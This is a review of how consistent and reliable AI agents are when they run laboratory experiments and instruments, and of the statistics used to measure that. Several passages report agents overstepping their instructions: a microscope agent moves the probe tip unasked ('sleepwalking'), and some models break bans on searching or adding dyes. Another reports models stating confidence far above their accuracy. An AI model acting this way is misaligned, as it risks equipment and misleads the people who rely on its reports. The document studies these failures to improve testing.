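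Even with identical starting experiments, o3's later choices were enough to make its campaigns diverge. When Cissé and colleagues gave o3 the same 50 starting experiments in 20 campaigns, without Bayesian optimisation, the final results had a standard deviation of 3.4, compared with 2.9 when o3 chose its own starting experiments.

The variation also depended on the task. In a simulation of pétanque, a game in which players throw balls at a target, GPT-5 averaged 99.2 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.9. The physics of a thrown ball is well understood and many different throws score highly, whereas the chemistry literature contains conflicting advice.

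### How extra information changed the results

Cissé and colleagues also gave GPT-5 their own 2020 paper on this chemistry. After 25 experiments, the average best rate was 18.5, compared with 7.5 without the paper. By the end of the campaigns, the standard deviation was lower with the paper (1.5 versus 4.2), but so was the average (21.8 versus 25.1), and none of the 20 campaigns found the best mixture. The likely reason is that Cissé and colleagues had dismissed salt in the paper, and later experiments showed it to be useful. The results were more consistent partly because the campaigns shared this mistake.

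In another test, GPT-5 received a spreadsheet of the 1,027 real experiments behind the simulation. Most chemists would start by repeating the best one, but GPT-5 did so in only 8 of 20 campaigns. It reached the best rate at some point in 11 of the 20. The newer GPT-5.2 reached it in all 20 of its campaigns, usually in the first experiment.

Newer models also followed one instruction more reliably. When told never to add dyes, GPT-5 complied throughout all ten campaigns, o3 in two of ten, and o4-mini in none. But when told not to search the literature, GPT-5 complied in only half of 20 campaigns. A laboratory that relies on an instruction therefore has to test that specific instruction.

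### Repeating a decision in a real laboratory

The same research group then used GPT-5.1 to direct a robotic laboratory. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues) reports 912 physical experiments from the catalyst search in which human experts outperformed the model. The researchers had GPT-5.1 propose the first batch of 16 mixtures 20 times, without running the experiments, instead of repeating the whole campaign many times. They did the same for batch 24, when the model had results from the 23 earlier batches.

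The proposals became more alike as results accumulated. The average distance between two versions of a batch, measured across all 25 ingredients, fell from 0.18 for the first batch to 0.07 for batch 24. One successful recipe combined a particular light-absorbing nanoparticle with ascorbic acid, a platinum compound and a detergent. It accounted for 2 of the 320 mixtures proposed for the first batch and 194 of the 320 for batch 24, and appeared in all 20 versions of that batch.

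This suggests that GPT-5.1 was using the experimental results, unlike the agents that Gupta, Hartford and Liu tested with shuffled outcomes in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. Those agents were open-weight models choosing experiments in genetics and molecular chemistry, and conventional optimisation methods consistently beat them. In the hydrogen simulation, however, o3 averaged 24.6 from the shared starting experiments, compared with 12.0 for Bayesian optimisation. The tasks differ, but the older finding no longer holds for language models in general.

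Repeating the proposals also exposed a consistent error. In most of the repeats in which GPT-5.1 attempted the calculation, it treated the platinum compound as if it were pure platinum, which makes up only about 40% of the compound's mass.

Yeow and colleagues ran two physical campaigns from the same point, after batch 23. They measured each campaign's best mixture 15 times and got averages of 117 and 103 micromoles per hour, with standard deviations of 17 and 15. Chance variation in the measurements would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. But the two campaigns used different prompts, and people restarted several failed batches in the second, so the gap does not measure how much the model varies when given the same request.

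At batch 29 of the first of these campaigns, the model went back to an older recipe with less platinum, although it had already found a better one. The team gave it a new prompt and repeated the last four batches, but the same error returned. Yeow and colleagues blame the limited amount of text the model could process at once, together with failures of its data-analysis tool.

The robot's dosing errors also added variation. Of 143 doses of solid ingredients, 28% were off by at least 0.2 milligrams, the smallest step the model could request. Only 0.3% of the 4,526 liquid doses were off by a full step. The software recorded the actual amounts and passed them to the model, which could account for the errors.

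### Operating an X-ray nanoprobe

A model that operates an instrument has to turn a request into exact movements and settings. *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (Vriza, Prince and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an X-ray nanoprobe at Argonne National Laboratory, which scans a sample with a very narrow X-ray beam. One agent wrote the control code, another checked it and a third interpreted the images.

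Each model attempted each of three tasks four times. The easiest was to scan a square 100 micrometres wide at a given resolution and exposure time. The second was to find a particle in an image and move the beam there. The hardest was to choose a bright, isolated particle and work out its coordinates. This required comparing one kind of image, which showed particles that diffracted the beam strongly, with another, which showed whether those particles were isolated or part of a cluster.

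*It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* reports that only OpenAI's o3 consistently chose the right place in the study's hardest task. Its success rate was 100%, compared with 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had high variance, and 0% for GPT-4o-mini. Advice from people helped the models call the right functions but did not help much with reading the images.

### Do stronger models vary less?

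The wide range of success rates at Argonne reflects differences between models, and o3 succeeded in all four of its attempts. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* treats the range as evidence that the process itself is unstable, and argues that a more powerful model does not cure inconsistency. For this task, the o3 result is evidence against that claim.

It is weak evidence, however, because a model that succeeds half the time still has about a 6% chance of four successes in a row. GPT-4o-mini was also consistent, in that it failed every time. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, results vary most at a success rate of 50% and not at all at 0% or 100%. A model that improves from 0% to 25% therefore becomes less consistent, and its consistency starts to rise again only once its success rate passes 50%.

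Other results support the claim when the work is more open-ended. GPT-5 is newer than o3 but varied more in the hydrogen search. When *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* gave GPT-5.5 the same light-emission data four times, the model fitted one peak in one run and two in the other three. As models get stronger, they seem to become consistent sooner on tasks with one clear answer, such as finding a point in an image or the best row in a spreadsheet. When several approaches are plausible, a stronger model may carry out each one better without choosing the same one every time.

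At Argonne, even o3 sometimes invented code in the easiest task, and the agent that checked the code helped to correct it. By September 2026, agents at the same nanoprobe had a fixed set of tools for coarse scans, fine scans and finding features in images, according to *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026). The scientist kept control of the goal, the interpretation and any consequential decision.

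### Errors on an atomic force microscope

*Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of instrument work. Its system, AILA, operates an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. The benchmark, AFMBench, has 100 tasks that run on the physical microscope, and 69 require more than one tool. For example, the agent might have to record an image of graphite and then calculate its surface friction and roughness.

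The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all at temperature zero. GPT-4o succeeded 65% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 32.8%. GPT-4o did best on tasks that required only information from the microscope's documentation (88.3%) and much worse on tasks that required only data analysis (33.3%).

The models failed in different ways. GPT-4o's most common error was writing faulty code, at 21.7%, followed by departing from the instructions, at 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often passed tasks to the wrong agent, such as microscope work to the agent that analyses data. Its error rate from this was 28.3%, even though it had beaten the other models on written questions about materials science.

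The most worrying errors were actions that nobody had requested. In one case, GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, the small arm that holds the tip, but it also moved the tip, which can be risky. In another, it was asked to record an image and calculate friction, but it also did extra work. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and saw it in other models too. The final answer can still be correct, so a benchmark that checks only the answer could miss an action that might damage the microscope.

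Mandal and colleagues also compared AILA's usual team of agents with a single agent that had direct access to all the tools. Each design attempted ten tasks three times with GPT-4o. The team succeeded 70% of the time and the single agent 58%, but with only 30 attempts each, chance could easily explain the gap. On a longer experiment, GPT-4o completed all of the work with some prompts and only part of it with others, and did better with more detailed instructions.

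All four models date from 2024, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. The unrequested actions may be more likely to persist in newer models. Zhu and Cai argue that agents can gain access to whole experimental workflows faster than they learn to follow instructions reliably.

### Writing protocols for a robot

Some evaluations check only the protocol, which avoids the cost of physical experiments. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) built a system that turns a chemist's request into instructions for a robot that dispenses liquids. They tested 20 versions of it on five experiments and compared the protocols with human-written ones. The simplest experiment required eight vials with different amounts of naphthalene dissolved in methanol. The hardest required following four reactions over six different lengths of time and moving samples between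 two plates.

The choice of model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a reasoning model, reduced errors in the chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks. The best versions also used several specialised agents and checked their own work. On the difficult experiments, they scored above 0.89 on F1, which is 1 when a protocol contains every required step and no wrong ones. At a score of 0.89, a protocol with as many missing steps as wrong ones lacks about one required step in nine. F1 also does not show which step is missing, although forgetting to cap a vial of volatile solvent could be much worse than forgetting to stir.

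Panapitiya and colleagues also noticed variation in the process. The agents sometimes produced the final protocol earlier than intended, so the team made the system stop writing as soon as a complete protocol appeared. In long conversations, the model could also ignore its original instructions, which was one reason the team added the self-checks. They used ordinary code to convert the protocol into the robot's file format because they found it more reliable than a language model.

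These scores do not measure whether the chemistry would have worked. Zhu and Cai point out that different tests are needed to check whether an instrument carried out its commands correctly and whether the result is scientifically valid. For example, a robot can dispense every liquid correctly and still produce the wrong compound.

### Why few teams repeat physical campaigns

The main reason for simulating experiments is that physical ones use chemicals and robot time, and an X-ray facility has to share its beam among many research groups. In Cissé and colleagues' first comparison, five models and Bayesian optimisation each ran 20 campaigns of 150 simulated experiments, or 18,000 experiments in total. That is about 20 times as many as Yeow and colleagues ran physically in their whole project.

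Repeating experiments is practical on very cheap instruments. *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (Kitchin, 2025) describes a teaching device with a coloured light and a sensor that anyone can control over the internet. A measurement takes one or two seconds, so 18,000 would take five to ten hours. Users had run more than 73,000 by early 2025. But the sensor's readings rise almost in proportion to the brightness of the light, which makes the device much easier to model than a catalyst.

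Physical repeats are also never quite identical, so a difference between two campaigns may not come from the model. Yeow and colleagues replaced their stock solutions at least every four days and used two batches of nanoparticles. After batch 20, they shortened the light exposure from 60 minutes to 15 because the hydrogen detector had been reaching its limit.

With only a few repeats, a team can easily miss rare failures. If one campaign in 20 goes badly wrong, a team that runs three campaigns has an 86% chance of seeing no such failure, and a team that runs 20 still has a 36% chance. The agent system AutoScientists, for example, scored 0.8377 ± 0.0037 over three runs, compared with 0.8088 ± 0.0058 for a single agent. The gap is several times larger than either margin, but three runs are too few to estimate how often the system would fail badly.

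Yeow and colleagues requested the same batch from the model 20 times. This takes only computing time, so a laboratory could do this before any important decision. The repeated requests show how much the model's choices vary at that point in a campaign, but not how a different batch would have changed the results and therefore the model's later choices.

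## How is consistency measured, and how many runs does it take?

Average accuracy over repeated runs does not show how much a model's results vary between runs. In the earlier example, both models have 80% accuracy, but Model A fails the same tasks every time, while Model B has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task in every run. Several measures can distinguish the two models, but they capture different aspects of consistency and can be misleading when there are only a few runs.

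### At least one success, or success every time

Two common measures have confusingly similar names. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

These are the averages over all tasks for five runs:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
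|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The erratic model looks almost perfect by pass@5. Pass@k is useful if somebody can pick out the successful run, for example by testing five versions of a program. But it does not measure whether the model itself can tell which version is correct, as *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A laboratory that runs an agent unattended needs to know the agent's pass^k.

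Evaluators don't know *p* in practice, so they have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains the standard method, which considers every possible group of *k* observed runs. If three of five runs succeed, there are ten ways to choose three of the five. All ten groups contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Only one group contains three successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 10%.

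Cubing the observed success rate, which gives 0.6³ = 22% here, overestimates pass^3 on average. If the true success rate is 0.6, the true pass^3 is 0.22, but the cubed rate from five runs averages 0.30. Evaluators also have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging across tasks. Raising Model A's overall accuracy to the fifth power would give 0.33 instead of 0.80 and make Model A look like Model B.

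Comparing the two measures can show what kind of progress a model has made. Milletarì and Kundu tested the open-weight model Qwen-3.8-27B before and after further training on simulated office work. The average success rate rose in all five areas of business, for example from 0.479 to 0.624 in banking support. Pass@20 hardly changed, while pass^k improved more, so the training had mainly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already do sometimes.

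### The outcome-consistency score and its correction

Both pass@k and pass^k rise with accuracy, so neither measures consistency alone. A model that fails every task on every run is perfectly consistent, but it scores 0 on both. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a score that treats repeated failure like repeated success. For each task, they take the observed success rate *p̂* and calculate

outcome consistency = (2*p̂* − 1)²

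A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if the runs split evenly. With five runs, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and a 3–2 split scores 0.04, whichever outcome is in the majority. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

The preprint of their paper used a different formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* records:

1 − *s*² / [*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)]

Here *s*² is the sample variance of the outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. (The original also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The formula was supposed to give a smooth scale, but it gave zero to every task without a unanimous outcome. For *K* runs, the sample variance of such data is always

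*s*² = [*K* / (*K* − 1)] × *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)

The term *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) cancels out, so every task with mixed outcomes scores 1 − *K*/(*K* − 1) = −1/(*K* − 1). With five runs this is −0.25, and the software replaced negative scores with zero. A task with four successes in five runs therefore got the same consistency score as a task with three. The average over all tasks was the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome.

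Four people (Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado) independently reported the mistake. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* attributes it to the factor *K*/(*K* − 1). Removing that factor is not enough, however, because the fraction would then equal exactly 1 and mixed tasks would still score zero. The final paper also changes the denominator to 0.25, the largest variance that pass/fail outcomes can have:

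1 − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / 0.25 = (2*p̂* − 1)²

The corrected score is still too high on average when there are few runs. A task with a true success rate of 0.8 should score 0.36, but chance makes some sets of runs look more uniform than the model is. The expected excess is 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*, so the average score is 0.36 + 0.128 ≈ 0.49 with five runs, 0.57 with three and 0.42 with ten. Even a model that succeeds half the time would average 0.20 over five runs instead of zero.

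Princeton deliberately chose this version to describe the observed runs rather than estimate the model's long-run behaviour. But readers can't compare scores from studies with different numbers of runs unless they correct for the excess. Multiplying the score by *K*, subtracting 1 and dividing by *K* − 1 removes the excess, which turns 0.488 back into 0.36.

### Steps and resources

Two runs can both succeed and still follow different procedures. Rabanser and colleagues compare the steps of each pair of runs in two ways. The first uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often each type of action occurs. The divergence is 0 if the actions occur in the same proportions and, on the usual scale, 1 if the runs share no type of action. The second uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of actions into the other, divided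 by the length of the longer sequence. They subtract each result from 1 so that higher scores mean more similar runs.

Suppose one run calibrates an instrument, scans a sample, fits the data and writes a report, and another takes the same steps but scans before calibrating. The action frequencies are identical, so their similarity is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in four steps, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Only the edit distance detects the change in order, which matters because the second run scanned the sample with an uncalibrated instrument. Neither measure would detect a change from 80°C to 120°C if the software recorded only that the agent had called a heating tool.

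The final paper calculates similarity from the divergence itself, whereas Princeton's earlier description uses its square root. If one run divides its calls equally between searching and coding, and another only searches, the final paper's method gives a similarity of 0.69 and the earlier method gives 0.44. The earlier method also compares only successful runs, because failures can differ for unrelated reasons. This restriction suits a laboratory that wants to know whether a working procedure is stable, but it leaves out runs that failed because the agent skipped a step.

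For resources such as cost, time and number of calls, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, average this ratio over the types of resource, and calculate

resource consistency = exp(−average ratio)

If an analysis costs $2 on average with a standard deviation of $0.50, the ratio is 0.25 and the score for cost is 0.78. The score includes failed runs, so an agent that sometimes stops early can score badly even if all its successful runs cost the same.

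### Comparing answers in pairs

Scientific results are often numbers or explanations that don't simply pass or fail. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, offer a more general method. The evaluator chooses a function *k* that rates the similarity of two outputs from 0 to 1, then averages it over all pairs:

*U* = average of *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) over all pairs of runs *i* and *j*

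Statisticians call this kind of average a U-statistic. The function that compares two answers might require identical text, or use another language model to judge whether they mean the same thing. For a fitted exponent, a laboratory could count two values as alike if they differ by less than the measurement uncertainty.

If four of five runs give one answer and the fifth gives another, six of the ten pairs agree, so *U* is 0.6. If the runs are independent, having only a few doesn't bias *U*, because no run is compared with itself. For pass/fail results, the outcome-consistency score without its excess is 2*U* − 1, or 0.2 in this case.

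Raj and colleagues also propose a test of perfect consistency, based on how far the average similarity over many tasks falls below 1, but it adds little. No similarity can exceed 1, so the true average can be 1 only if every pair matches, and a single genuine disagreement is enough to rule out perfect consistency. If all the pairs match, the estimated variance is zero and the test statistic is undefined. The average and its margin of error are more informative.

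Raj and colleagues' method for comparing steps is more useful, because it separates the effect of rewording a request from ordinary variation. It needs at least two runs with the original request and two with altered versions. If runs within each group resemble each other more than they resemble runs in the other group, the alteration has probably changed the agent's behaviour. They also use a version of edit distance that gives later differences more weight, since agents often explore at first and should settle on a course by the end. In a laboratory, though, an early difference such as picking up the wrong sample can be just as serious.

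### Differences between tasks and between runs

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, borrow a measure from psychology and medicine called the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance in success rate between tasks, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. Model A has an intraclass correlation of 1 because all its variation is between tasks, while Model B has 0 because all its variation is between runs.

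Mustahsan and colleagues ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o had 6.6% accuracy and an intraclass correlation of 0.304, compared with 44.2% and 0.629 for GPT-5. They concluded that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more accurate. But their figures imply that the variance between runs of the same question was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied more from run to run. GPT-4o failed almost every question almost every time, which is consistent but leaves little difference between questions, and that lowers the intraclass correlation.

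A high intraclass correlation therefore means that one run can distinguish the tasks an agent usually solves from those it usually fails, but the agent's results may still vary between runs of the same task. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend also reporting the variance within tasks, which helps readers avoid mistaking a high correlation for steady results.

Their estimates were also too high when they used few runs. On the easiest GAIA questions, GPT-4o's intraclass correlation was 0.648 with two runs per question and 0.561 with 64. They calculated σ_b² from each question's average score, which varies by chance even between equally difficult questions. Subtracting σ_w² divided by the number of runs from σ_b² corrects for this and lowers the two-run estimate to about 0.57. Without the correction, the estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier questions and about 32 on the hardest.

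A similar calculation can show how much an agent's setup matters. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four tasks in astronomy and genomics that involved finding and operating a published specialist model. They tested 432 configurations, varying the instructions, time limit, underlying language model and other settings, and ran each configuration five times per task. On the three tasks where the specialist model was worth using, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, so a single run of each would be a poor way to choose between two configurations.

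Their results also show why it matters how unfinished runs are counted. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.727 for estimating the redshift of galaxies to 0.986 for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. It was 0.825 for predicting how RNA folds. But these scores cover only completed runs, and 38% of the RNA runs did not finish in time, which is also a failure for a laboratory waiting for a result.

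### Repeated emergencies in a simulated cockpit

Aircraft emergencies are a good test of consistency because the manual specifies what to do. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as the monitoring pilot in two types of light aircraft. The models read instruments and operated switches in 73 simulated emergencies, such as engine failures and electrical fires. They did not receive the text of the procedures. A run succeeded only if the model achieved every goal without breaking a safety rule.

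Each model attempted each emergency three times. The simulator is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same final state, and any difference between runs must come from the model or the service hosting it. In 268 of the 876 combinations of model and emergency (30.6%), the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

Two models had almost the same success rate but differed in how often they succeeded three times in a row:

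| Model | Success rate | pass^3 | Tasks with three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.589 | 0.507 | 37 of 73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.594 | 0.425 | 31 of 73 |

A model that always failed the same tasks would have a pass^3 of about 0.59, and one with the same chance of success on every task would have about 0.21. Both tested models are closer to 0.59, and Qwen is the closer of the two. But the gap between them is only six tasks, and another three runs might shrink or reverse it.

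The repeated runs also helped explain the failures. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, the researchers checked whether it had taken that step in either of the other two runs of the same task. Depending on the model, it had done so for 44 to 89% of the omitted steps, which means it could take those steps but did not do so reliably. Someone who saw only the failed run might have concluded that the model didn't know the procedure.

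Three runs still miss much of the variation. If a model succeeds on a task 90% of the time, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all have the same outcome, compared with 35% for ten runs. So the true share of tasks with variable outcomes is probably higher than 30.6%.

### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs a laboratory needs depends on how precisely it wants to estimate an agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 56% to 94%. Estimating a success rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 runs, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 250.

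The average score on a whole benchmark settles much sooner, because high and low results on different questions partly cancel out. Blackwell and colleagues calculated the range in which a repeat of the whole experiment should fall:

*x̄* ± *t* × *s* × √(1/*n* + 1/*n*′)

Here *x̄* is the average score over *n* runs of the benchmark, *s* is the standard deviation of those scores, *n*′ is the number of runs in the repeat, and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution. If five runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of another five should fall within about 3.5 points of the first average 95% of the time. For the 2024 models tested at temperature zero, three runs were usually enough to narrow this range to a width of one percentage point. This result applies to average scores on simple questions about directions, so three runs may not be enough for a single task.

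Rare failures take far more runs to detect. If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this rate is close to 3/*n* (the rule of three). The table shows how many runs without a failure are needed to show that the failure rate is below a given limit.

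| Limit on failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The rule of three overestimates the upper limit on the failure rate when the sample is very small. After four runs without a failure, it gives 75%, while the exact calculation gives 53%.

Short tests can easily miss a dangerous failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 requests. On a benchmark of 313 requests, the model would have a 73% chance of producing no harmful output. Longer tests are affordable for some purely computational work. At the $1.68 and 15 minutes that Miao and colleagues reported for one data analysis, 3,000 runs would cost about $5,000 and take 750 hours of running time, though a laboratory could do many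 runs in parallel. If each run instead included an hour-long experiment on a single robot, the test would take 125 days.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, that the failure rate stays constant and that somebody notices every failure. A server fault can spoil many runs at once, and an update can change the failure rate. If the laboratory's checks catch only half of the failures, 3,000 runs with no detected failures show only that the true rate is below about 1 in 500.

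A laboratory should also decide in advance when to stop testing. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control software trained by trial and error, it takes 45 runs with no failures, or 77 with one, to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. A laboratory that plans 45 runs and extends the test to 77 only if there is a failure gives the system two chances to pass, so a system with a failure rate of exactly 5% would pass about 14.5% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

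The tested runs must also resemble the later work. Three thousand runs of one protocol say little about a different protocol. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate over *M* tasks with *N* runs each:

variance of the average = σ_b²/*M* + σ_w²/(*M* × *N*)

Running each task more times reduces only the second term. In a simulation of 20 tasks, each run 20 times, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

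With a fixed budget, a laboratory that wants to estimate accuracy on new requests should therefore test many tasks a few times each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which the variance between tasks (σ_b²) is five times the variance within tasks (σ_w²). Testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten tasks 40 times each. Measuring consistency requires at least two runs per task. A laboratory that will use one fixed protocol every night should instead spend most of its runs on that protocol.

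## Can anyone tell in advance when the model will fail?

Repeated runs show how reliable a model is on tested tasks, but a laboratory also needs a warning when the model is likely to fail on new ones. The warning can come from the model's own output or from a separate program that examines the task. It is usually a confidence score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of success.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

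Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of success. If a model states a confidence of 0.8 on many tasks, it should solve about 80% of them. Evaluators check this by sorting the tasks into groups with similar confidence and calculating

calibration error = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of tasks in group *i*, *N* is the total number of tasks, *a*ᵢ is the share of the group that the model solved, and *c*ᵢ is the group's average confidence.

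Discrimination is the ability of the scores to rank tasks that will succeed above tasks that will fail. Evaluators pair every solved task with every failed one and calculate

discrimination = (pairs in which the solved task has the higher score + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives about 0.5. Statisticians call this measure AUROC.

The Brier score combines both properties. If *c*ⱼ is the confidence on task *j*, and *y*ⱼ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

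Brier loss = average of (*c*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)² over all tasks

A lower loss is better, but Princeton reports 1 minus the loss, so there a higher score is better.

Suppose three models each solve 80 of 100 tasks but give different confidence scores:

| Model | Confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.8 on every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.9 on 80 tasks (72 solved), 0.4 on 20 tasks (8 solved) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
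| E | 0.99 on the same 80 tasks, 0.95 on the same 20 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Model D has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one solved and one failed task. The solved task has the higher score in 72 × 12 = 864 of them, and another 672 are tied and count half, so discrimination is (864 + 336) / 1,600 = 0.75. The Brier loss is (72 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.9² + 8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.12.

Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which 20 tasks it will fail. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn that if all of a model's scores are close to its average accuracy, its calibration error looks excellent even though the scores contain no information about individual tasks. Model E's scores are far too high, but they rank the tasks as well as Model D's do.

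### Sending doubtful tasks to a person

A laboratory could accept Model D's answers on the 80 tasks with a score of 0.9 and give the other 20 tasks to a person. The error rate among accepted answers would fall from 20% to 10%, but the person would redo eight tasks that the model had solved. With Model C, the laboratory could only pick the 20 tasks for the person at random, which would leave the error rate at about 20%.

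Discrimination is how well the scores separate successes from failures, while calibration helps a laboratory decide which scores are low enough to call for a review. Suppose a review costs $20 and always corrects any error, while an uncorrected error ruins a sample worth $100. A review is worth its cost if the chance of failure is above 20%. With Model D, reviewing the 20 doubtful tasks costs $400 and the eight remaining errors cost $800, for a total of $1,200. Reviewing every task would cost $2,000, and so would reviewing none. A laboratory that believed Model E's scores would review nothing, because even the lower score of 0.95 implies only a 5% chance of failure.

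The laboratory can easily correct Model E's scores by testing the model on tasks with known answers, then replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.95 with 0.4. This kind of adjustment would not help Model C. The test has to be large enough to estimate error rates precisely. Eight errors in 80 accepted answers are compatible with a true error rate between about 5% and 19%.

### Asking the model for its confidence

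The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. In a laboratory, the timing matters because a score can't save a sample that a robot has already used up. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) instead describes asking beforehand. The model estimates its chance of success from the task's instructions alone, without access to the files or tools. The researchers average five such estimates and compare the result with the model's success rate over repeated attempts.

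Current models differ greatly in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers but was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under normal conditions and slightly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. None of the models tested declined to answer a question.

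*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models had a lower Brier loss than the human tester, but several had a higher loss than random guessing with suitably low confidence would give. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved in newer agents, while discrimination mostly worsened on one of their two benchmarks.

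Confidence scores also tend to be least reliable on hard tasks, where a laboratory most needs them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but were more overconfident on harder tasks. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of visual material from the life sciences, had models rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Even among answers rated 4 or 5, no model was right more than 30% of the time.

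### Reading confidence from token probabilities

Another approach uses the probabilities the model computes for its tokens. This requires almost no extra computation, but many hosted services don't provide the probabilities. They also reflect uncertainty about wording. If a model answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half, each version has a probability of only 50%, although both give the same answer.

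Müller and colleagues tested up to 20 open-weight models on questions in subjects including physics, chemistry and biology, and collected 685,000 responses. When asked for a single answer letter, many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one option, whether it was right or wrong. Some reasoning models did the same, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 gave more useful probabilities. The confidence that models stated did not correlate with accuracy among the instruction-trained models, and tracked it only slightly better among the reasoning models.

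Changing one setting can reverse what a token probability indicates. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. In the smaller of two versions, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on. A laboratory that changed this setting would have to retest its probability cut-off.

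### Disagreement between runs as a warning

Variation between runs can provide a confidence score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes named KRAS G12D instead.

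Their method samples ten answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model checks. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If six name G12C and four name G12D, it is 0.67, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A laboratory can reject answers above a chosen limit or send them to a person. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on hosted models that hide their token probabilities.

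Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with a discrimination score of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models tested are now old, but the method does not depend on a particular model.

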